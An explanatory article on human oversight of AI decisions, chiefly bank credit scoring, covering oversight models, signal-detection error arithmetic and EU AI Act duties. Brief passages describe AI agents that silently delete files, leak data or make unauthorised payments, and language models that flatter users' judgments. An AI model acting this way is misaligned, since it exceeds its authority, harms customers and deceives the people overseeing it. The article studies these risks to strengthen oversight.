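# Human oversight and intervention in AI-supported decisions: how they are measured, and how ethical, security and compliance concerns affect them

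## What human oversight of AI-supported decisions is

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an AI system and step in when something goes wrong. An AI-supported decision is a decision about a person, case or action in which an AI system either contributes a score, recommendation, draft or default, or makes the decision itself, subject to human review. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies all make such decisions.

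In consumer lending, for example, software turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a credit score, and a loan officer looks at the result. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from a Berlin research institute, describes how this works at German banks, where the score is converted into a green, yellow or red signal. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews it and decides. The signal is the system's output, and the analyst is the overseer, a person assigned to monitor the system with authority to intervene. The analyst monitors the system by checking the signal against everything else in the file, and intervenes by acting on what that check reveals. One bank adviser recalled never expecting the bank to offer a mortgage to a couple on parental leave, until a caseworker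 said to process their application by hand. If the system had already rejected the couple, approving them would have been an override, which is an intervention that replaces one of the system's outputs with the overseer's own decision. Front-desk staff see the same scores but have no say over a clear green or red, so they use the system without overseeing it.

Most of the systems in the German study run on fixed if-then rules rather than machine learning, but banks that use AI for credit scoring report a similar division of labour between people and software. In workshops summarised in the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), 13 banks said that their models support human decisions, although they sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans.

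### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest current definition of human oversight. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It describes oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, often within a distributed organisation, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

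Oversight is "deliberate" because an organisation has to set it up. A bank, for example, appoints someone to check credit scores, trains that person and gives the role a place in the organisation. A clerk who notices an odd score by chance is not exercising oversight. Oversight is "distributed" because one person rarely does all of it. An operator may watch single outputs while an expert takes the borderline cases and developers track the system's behaviour over months. But people who share the work may leave problems to each other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and wrote down who did what.

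Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence of a problem is strong enough to act on. To intervene, the overseer must understand when to act and have the power to do so.

Oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to spot a bad output that may look normal and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person and the system together to outperform either one alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than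 the better of the two alone, although combining them improved performance where the AI did not already outperform the people.

Oversight is nominal when a human is formally involved but cannot or does not change outcomes. The EU's data protection supervisor gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but heavy workloads gave them little opportunity to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

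### In, on and over the loop

Designers and regulators usually describe human oversight by the overseer's position relative to a "loop" of automated decision-making. An overseer in the loop approves each decision. An overseer on the loop monitors the system while it runs and can step in. An overseer over the loop sets goals and reviews aggregate results.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a more precise way to distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop control, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan cannot go out without an officer's signature, inaction stops it, and the officer is in the loop. If the loan goes out unless the officer vetoes it within the hour, the officer is on the loop. Baum and Laux also separate kinds of on-the-loop control by timing. A person may watch in real time, review logs daily or weekly and so change only future decisions,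 or set limits in advance on what the system may do. The last two are close to what other writers call over the loop.

Each position has a drawback. The table draws mainly on Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

| Position | Suits | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | High-stakes individual decisions, such as bail, diagnosis or large loans | Slowest of the three, with human time spent on every case | Errors that slip through once approval becomes a reflex |
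| On the loop | Operational queues, such as fraud alerts and content moderation | Sustained attention over long uneventful stretches | Errors that arrive after vigilance has faded or alerts have piled up |
| Over the loop | Approval of a system before use, periodic audits | Little time per decision, but dependence on good aggregate records | Harm to individuals and gradual drift, both of which surface late |

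People can easily underestimate the time and attention that oversight requires. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles some three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing system, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift. The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how repeated approval requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

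A common approach is to combine positions according to the stakes, for instance by automating small loans under periodic audit and requiring a person to sign off loans above a set amount. European banks appear to be moving towards this approach. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that banks in the same 13-bank workshops aim for more human validation as risk rises. The researchers warn against generalising from so small a sample.

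Researchers disagree over whether being in the loop counts as oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows EU guidelines from 2019, recommends in-the-loop control for medium and high risks and on-the-loop supervision for low ones. Baum and Laux, by contrast, argue that an officer who must click "approve" on every file is part of the decision process, whereas an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it. One person can hold both roles but must then judge a process they also run, so Baum and Laux would add an independent reviewer at a higher level.

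Knowing a person's place in the process is not enough to know whether they catch errors. The usual definition of "human in the loop" requires only human input "at some level", which *Humanwashing* criticizes as so vague that it is practically meaningless. The ECB's findings support this criticism. For some banks, a human in the loop meant only someone who could explain a credit decision to a customer on request.

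### Forms of intervention

Overrides get most of the attention in research, but an overseer can act on much more than a single output. In rough order of scope, interventions include:

- correcting part of an output, as when a radiologist edits an AI-generated report
- overriding an output with a decision of one's own
- halting a process before its result takes effect
- flagging a case or escalating it to someone with more authority
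- recalibrating or retraining the system
- restricting the system to certain groups of cases
- suspending, redesigning or permanently withdrawing the system

Different people hold these powers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of behaviour across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides one finding, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. A researcher who counts only overrides would miss the committee's and the clinical lead's actions, which probably affect far more patients.

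Human oversight also includes deciding to leave an output alone. Baum and Laux point out that much of effective oversight consists of watching without intervening. In most records, this looks the same as not paying attention.

More human intervention does not always lead to better decisions. In an example from *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a credit model rates an applicant as low risk but flags the prediction as uncertain, and the lender overrides it and refuses the loan. If such refusals correlate with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, applicants from the affected group are worse off than if the lender had followed the model.

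### Reported, observed and effective oversight

Studies of oversight measure three different things, often under the same name. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for them. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people say their checking was. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as inspections, tests, questions and time spent. Effective oversight is whether the checking found and corrected the errors. For example, a loan officer may report on a questionnaire that they examine every score closely, and the bank's logs may show how often the officer opened the supporting documents, but neither establishes how many wrong scores the officer corrected.

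The three can differ widely. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks and missed it in 43. In 34 of those 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Behaviour was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

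When participants rated themselves more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run more checks, and were more likely to have found the defect. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones. This is a problem for surveys, which typically ask each respondent once and then compare respondents. Observed behaviour can also mislead. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect and about 43% where they missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Using keyboard activity to measure diligence would therefore have ranked the successful attempts below the unsuccessful ones. The study was small, and programming differs from judging a loan applicant, so the exact figures should not be applied to other settings.

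Effective oversight is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can plant errors, but a bank usually cannot tell which refusals were mistakes, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from checklists of required features to trials with human overseers. In these trials, overseers work with a system for a set period while testers record whether the overseers detect problematic outputs and correctly override them. A checklist is far cheaper, but an organisation could pass it with largely nominal oversight.

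### Ethical, security and compliance concerns

Organisations give many reasons for keeping people involved in AI decisions, and most fall under three headings.

Ethical concerns are about whether a decision treats people fairly and who answers for it. Discrimination is the standard example. Darapaneni and colleagues built a synthetic log of a loan-servicing agent and planted a gender bias in it to show that an audit of the log could recover it. The agent had no data on gender but inferred it from customers' names. At equal risk, it proposed adverse action, such as freezing an account, 6 percentage points more often for customers it took to be women. A reviewer reading one file at a time would have had little chance of noticing the bias. Accountability is a separate concern, because an organisation may use its overseer as a scapegoat. The EDPS argues that a failure should prompt an examination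 of the whole system, including its alerts and procedures, before anyone blames the overseer.

Security concerns cover leaks of confidential data, loss of control, and attacks, such as manipulating an input so that a model misreads it. Agents can also take harmful actions that nobody ordered. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently delete files, pass on sensitive information or make unauthorised payments. At a bank, such a payment could take money out of a customer's account before any employee knows of it.

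Compliance concerns are about satisfying outsiders who can impose penalties or withhold approval. A compliance framework is the set of laws, standards, internal policies and audits that an organisation must satisfy when it uses AI. For example, the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the more complex the model, the more human control a bank needs to explain outcomes when the regulator asks.

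Ethical, security and compliance concerns overlap. A discriminatory loan refusal is an ethical failure and may also be illegal, and a data leak can raise all three concerns. This makes it harder to measure the influence of each separately.

Many writers assume that ethical, security and compliance concerns lead to more human control. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), for example, write in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* that worries about bias and opacity have raised interest in human involvement, and that regulation creates legal requirements and practical incentives for it. The driver argument is that ethical and security challenges, together with compliance frameworks, cause organisations to exercise more human control over AI decisions. If it is right, a bank that comes under more pressure from any of these sources should give its overseers more to review or more power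 to intervene than it otherwise would.

The claim is plausible, but the evidence behind it needs checking. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators have embraced the human in the loop despite little empirical knowledge of how it works in real conditions. The kind of oversight that increases also matters. A bank worried about discrimination might appoint more loan officers to review its scores and still discriminate. In a European Commission (2025) experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, overseers were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair.

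## Theory: when an overseer can reduce errors

An overseer reduces errors only if they correct more errors than they introduce by overriding correct outputs. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly asked what a person needs in order to do this, such as enough authority and information. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signals from noise, can be used to calculate whether the corrections outnumber the new errors.

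### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this it sets out four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To reliably avert a risk, a person must have an action available that would avert it, know about both the risk and the action, be able to carry the action out, and want to do so. A loan officer who reviews credit scores could fail to meet any one of these conditions.

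Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer lacks it if the software lets no one change a red signal, or if head office routinely restores the original decision. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options, and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as a stop button that halts a whole production line. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using a tool that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

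Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which interventions would help. An officer who sees only a score cannot tell whether it is right. The order in which information arrives also matters. Someone who sees the score first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so Sterz and colleagues discuss having overseers reach their own view before the system shows its output.

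Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. After seven hours of reviewing files, an officer may have every document on the screen and full authority to change the result, but still click through without reading. This is not necessarily the officer's fault. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it.

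The overseer also has to want to reduce the risk. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved has a reason to accept a doubtful green signal, and a prejudiced officer might reverse sound approvals for applicants from one ethnic group. Accountability can strengthen or weaken the motivation to reduce risk. An officer who expects to explain every decision may read more carefully, but if only overrides require a written report, the same officer may accept a wrong score to avoid writing one.

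Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A bank officer who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to stop a bad decision is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if the bank's procedures name that officer as the person in charge.

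The four conditions come from conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". The conditions are therefore useful for diagnosing failures but poor at predicting how many errors an overseer will catch. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its results, as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A well-informed, well-meaning officer who reverses more good decisions than bad ones may seem to meet the four conditions but not the EDPS definition. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this officer lacks sufficient epistemic access, but establishing that would require looking at the outcomes first.

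### Meaningful human control

The four conditions concern the overseer. An older idea, meaningful human control, applies to the whole system of people and machines, including designers and managers who never see an individual case. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces this idea's name to a 2013 report on British weapons systems by the campaign group Article 36, and notes that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

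*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the term "meaningful human control" a philosophical foundation. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends both requirements from a single mind to a system of people, software and institutions, which yields two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

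A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. A system can give correct answers without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by relying on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs. Given a husky in the snow, it would have labelled it a wolf. Whether a system meets the condition therefore depends on how it would behave in different circumstances. A credit model that relied on postcodes might do well on past data and still reject a customer whose income had just doubled. Such a model would not track the bank's reason for using it, which is to lend to people who can repay.

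The tracing condition requires at least one person, in the design or use of the system, who both understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. It is not met if one person has the understanding and another accepts the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A bank could fail the condition in the same way, even with human overseers. Its data scientists might know that a model performs badly for self-employed applicants and expect loan officers to allow for this, while the officers, who sign the decisions, believe that the model works for everyone.

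On this account, control does not depend on someone approving each decision. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little control. But a bank could keep control of a fully automated system by using it only for standard loans whose risks its staff understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which might not cope safely with cyclists but could remain under control in lanes reserved for them.

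Control of this kind does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and so would a bank that deliberately built a discriminatory model. People may also disagree about whose reasons count, since shareholders, regulators and applicants want different things from a credit model. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as closer to a philosophy than to a theory that people can act on directly. That seems right for measurement at least, because an auditor could use tracking and tracing to decide what to ask but not to calculate a score.

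### Monitoring as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory covers decisions between two categories that look partly alike (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). For example, the files for a wrong credit score and a right one can look similar, so an overseer will sometimes miss a wrong score and sometimes reverse a right one. With the same skill and information, an overseer who makes one mistake less often will make the other more often.

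Three numbers are enough to work out whether review helps. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, h the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects) and f the false override rate (the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly reverses). In n decisions the AI makes n × p errors. The overseer removes h × n × p of them and adds f × n × (1 − p) new ones, which leaves

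errors after review = n × [p × (1 − h) + f × (1 − p)]

This is lower than n × p only if

h × p > f × (1 − p)

The rule holds for yes/no decisions because reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. With more than two options, an overseer can recognise a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one, so h should count only the errors that the overseer replaces with a right answer.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 50 wrong. A loan officer with a hit rate of 60% corrects 30 of the errors and misses 20. If the officer also reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 38 errors, for a total of 58, which is more than the 50 without review. With a false override rate of 1%, the officer would add 9 or 10 errors, for a total of about 30.

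Even a small false override rate can add many errors, because the AI makes so many correct decisions that the overseer could wrongly override. The more accurate the AI, the lower the false override rate must be for the overseer to reduce errors overall, as the table shows for an overseer with a 60% hit rate.

| AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors left if f is 4% | False override rate at which review breaks even |
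|---|---|---|
| 200 | 112 | 15% |
| 100 | 76 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 58 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 44 | 0.6% |

The table assumes that the hit rate stays the same as the AI improves, but it may fall. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that human reviewers could significantly reduce false matches by commercial face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to detect. If credit models behave similarly, a better model would lower both p and h.

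The hit rate alone is a poor measure of an overseer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that someone who rejects everything detects every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models acting as overseers, illustrates its measures with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. In the loan example, an overseer with those rates would turn 50 errors into about 550. The study also records whether an overseer who rejects a wrong recommendation names the criterion that the recommendation violated, because a generally suspicious overseer will sometimes be right by accident.

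#### Sensitivity and threshold

Both h and f depend on two underlying quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold is how strong the evidence of an error has to be before they intervene. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, use the standard formula for sensitivity:

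d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the officer with a 4% false override rate, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.04) is −1.75, so d′ is about 2.0. With a 1% false override rate and the same hit rate, d′ is about 2.6. The officer could not make this improvement just by being more cautious, because caution lowers h as well as f. They would have to get better at telling wrong scores from right ones. To find possible improvements, Gaube and colleagues suggest examining whether the relevant cues reach the overseer, whether the overseer notices them, and whether they interpret them correctly. A bank could address the first of these by putting payslips next to the score.

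Caution can still help an officer whose sensitivity does not change. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Signal detection theory expresses it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence in the file would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. In a simplified form of the formula that Peh and colleagues give, the overseer should intervene when this ratio exceeds

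(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

With 950 right decisions, 50 wrong ones and both kinds of error equally serious, the threshold is 19, the ratio above which the output is more likely to be wrong than right. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, the officer with a d′ of 2.0 intervenes once the ratio reaches about 4.5, when the score still has roughly an 80% chance of being right. If the officer waited for a ratio of 19, the hit rate would fall from 60% to 32%, but the false override rate would fall from 4% to 0.7%. About 40 errors would remain instead of 58, and the officer would make about 22 overrides instead of 68.

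Rarer errors raise the threshold further. If the AI got only 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the overseer should override only when the ratio reaches 99. More harmful false overrides also raise it: at the original error rate, the threshold doubles to 38 if reversing a right decision does twice as much harm as missing a wrong one.

A reviewer who increases the number of errors can still reduce total harm if missed errors are more harmful than false overrides. If missing a wrong decision does ten times as much harm as reversing a right one, the 50 errors cause 500 units of harm without review. After review by the officer who leaves 58 errors, the 20 missed errors cause 200 units and the 38 false overrides cause 38, for a total of 238. This officer's review reduces harm as long as a missed error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false override. However, people may disagree about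 how harmful each error is. For example, a wrongly refused mortgage costs the bank some interest but may prevent the applicant from buying a home.

Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as two ways of setting a threshold that is wrong for the stakes. Telling overseers the stakes may not correct this, because Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the actual payoffs.

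Measuring an individual overseer is also difficult when errors are rare. An officer who sees two wrong scores and corrects both has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A common fix, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong scores, giving this officer a hit rate of 83%. A bank could not get these counts from its records, which would show that the officer in the first example made 68 overrides but not that only 30 were right.

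### Layers of oversight

Reviewing single outputs is only one way to reduce errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, but they work with different information and over different periods.

At a bank, the loan officer works in the real-time layer and acts on one score before it does harm. Data scientists in the systemic layer compare scores with repayments across thousands of loans and retrain the model if its performance drifts. A compliance officer might respond to a series of complaints by ordering them to retrain it. One person can fill several of these roles.

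In the break-even rule, the loan officer's skill determines h and f, while the data scientists mainly affect p. If they halve the AI's errors from 50 to 25 per 1,000, the improved model alone leaves fewer errors than the old model did with the more accurate of the two reviewers (about 30). Adding that reviewer to the improved model would reduce errors to about 20, but adding the reviewer with a 4% false override rate would raise them to 49. A bank that improves its model should therefore check whether its existing review still helps.

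The systemic layer can also reveal discrimination that is not visible in any single file. But it acts late, so it usually prevents future harm and does little for the applicants whose cases revealed the problem. It also depends on information from the other layers. A loan officer who corrects the same fault every week without reporting it protects those applicants but leaves the data scientists unaware of the fault.

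### How automation can erode the overseer's skills

So far the overseer's sensitivity has been a fixed quantity, but overseeing may itself reduce it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the ironies of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. A loan officer who switches from assessing every application by hand to confirming scores gets much less practice at spotting doubtful payslips, and the few cases that still need the officer's judgment may be the hardest. Sterz and colleagues note the related irony that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then appoint those experts to correct it.

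A working system can hide its overseer's loss of skill. The model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* adds up evidence from a baseline, the overseer's own capability and an automated checker. The more evidence there is in total, the fewer errors get through, whichever source supplies it. Suppose the overseer raises false alarms 5% of the time and nine units of evidence keep the miss rate for a given error at about 9%. If the checker then fails, the miss rate stays at about 9% when eight of the nine units come from the overseer's own skill, but rises to about 74% when those eight come from the checker.

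Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite studies linking sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill, and reports from programmers who feel distant from code they are supposed to review. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans that read fluently and developers treat the approvals as a sign of success. Further training would then favour confident, easily skimmed output, making the next overseer's job harder. The loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence on agents is self-reported, so it remains uncertain how quickly overseers lose their skills.

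To slow the decline, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, record their own view before seeing the system's, and rotate between tasks. They also recommend planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and keeping the role away from anyone who benefits from approval. They consider three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already running.
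- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that explanations rely on the very attention that is failing, and can increase misplaced trust.
- Better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on user approval cannot be relied on when users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs.

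A further reply is that automation may be worth some loss of skill. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, while the reviewer's hit rate falls from 60% to 30% and the false override rate stays at 1%. Total errors still fall from about 30 per 1,000 decisions to about 24. But in exceptional conditions, such as a recession that pushed the model's error rate up to 20%, the total would be about 148 with the less skilled reviewer, compared with 88 with one who had kept a 60% hit rate. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest where rare failures cause most of the harm.

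### Oversight as a relation among people

An overseer's skill may also depend on colleagues. The opinion essay *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that researchers and regulators focus too much on the relationship between a system and its designated human. It draws on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields including radiology, policing and financial trading develops through social interaction. If so, good oversight at a bank depends not only on choosing a knowledgeable loan officer but also on the officers' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people their decisions affect.

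AI could weaken the first of these relationships. An officer who sees a precise-looking risk score may feel no need to ask a colleague about a difficult case. Chatbots may have a similar effect by agreeing too readily. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. An officer who gets used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from a colleague.

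Contact with developers also matters, because loan officers know which applicants the model tends to misjudge and developers know which of those problems they can fix. Banks wants professionals to help collect and correct data and to monitor models, which would bring front-line knowledge into the systemic layer.

The essay does not measure how much consultation improves error detection, and colleagues can reinforce each other's mistakes as well as correct them. But if Banks is right, tests of overseers working alone may not accurately predict the errors they would catch in an ordinary office, where they can consult colleagues.

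### Whether oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems

A more fundamental objection is that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green argued this in 2022 after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or emphasise human discretion. Sterz and colleagues report that critics, particularly Green, point to a lack of evidence that people can reliably improve decisions by combining their own judgment with a system's. If people cannot provide the oversight a policy requires, the policy may mainly legitimise imperfect systems.

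The loan example shows how this could happen. Suppose a regulator would reject a credit model that gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, but accepts it on condition that a person reviews each decision. If the bank appoints the officer with a 4% false override rate, it meets the condition but makes 58 errors, 8 more than the model would alone. Green instead proposes a more institutional form of oversight, in which there must be evidence that people can oversee a system before they are required to do so.

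Sterz and colleagues reply that the research is mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems in some settings, and researchers have identified factors that help them do so. In one promising design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people restricted to the proposed set made more accurate decisions.

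Another reply, based on the four conditions, is that when overseers fail for lack of time, information or real authority, the fault lies in how the organisation set up the job, and it can often provide what they lack. This reply does not work for tasks that nobody could do, such as recognising from a single file that a model discriminates.

The burden of proof remains in dispute. Defenders of oversight requirements can treat a human reviewer as a sensible precaution until someone shows that the reviewer does harm, whereas Green would require the organisation to show first that the reviewer can do the job. A bank could try to show this before launch by testing its own officers on applications whose outcomes are known.

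## Laws, standards and official checklists: what they ask of overseers

Lawmakers have mostly treated human review as a sensible precaution. The EU's 2024 AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Data protection laws instead restrict significant decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation can often avoid the restriction by involving a person.

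### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds its own model, it is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

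The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. For instance, a loan officer would need to know that a model performs badly for self-employed applicants.

The second is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. This is a weak requirement, because an officer can describe automation bias accurately in training and still follow a wrong score afterwards. The provider also has little influence over some causes of the bias, such as the officer's caseload.

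Third, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. A loan officer who reads a score of 70 as a 70% chance of repayment, when it only ranks the applicant against others, might approve the wrong loans even if the model works as intended.

The fourth ability is to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software that let officers change a yellow signal but not a red one would be hard to reconcile with that ability.

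Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a credit model, a safe state might mean that new applications wait for a person instead of receiving an automatic refusal.

All five duties require providers to make oversight possible, so a provider can fulfil them even if no overseer ever overrides anything. The list does not cover the overseer's intentions, the last of the four conditions for effective oversight. Article 14 goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers double confirmation disproportionate.

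The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They can largely decide how to organise the work. The article sets no maximum caseload, so a bank would have to judge whether an officer with a minute and a half per file has the "necessary support". Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

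Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. A borrower may default years after a bank approves the loan, so a bank that kept logs for only six months would often have deleted the record of a decision before learning whether it was right. The logs may also omit what the loan officer did, such as which documents they opened before accepting the system's score.

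### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them that July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and hiring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices

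Some systems already in use may never have to comply. Under the amended Article 111 (EUR-Lex), the rules cover a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that began using a credit model in 2026 could therefore keep it for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying, as long as the model's design didn't change significantly.

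The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal title, now requires them to take measures to support that understanding. Its preamble cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

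### The word "solely" in the GDPR

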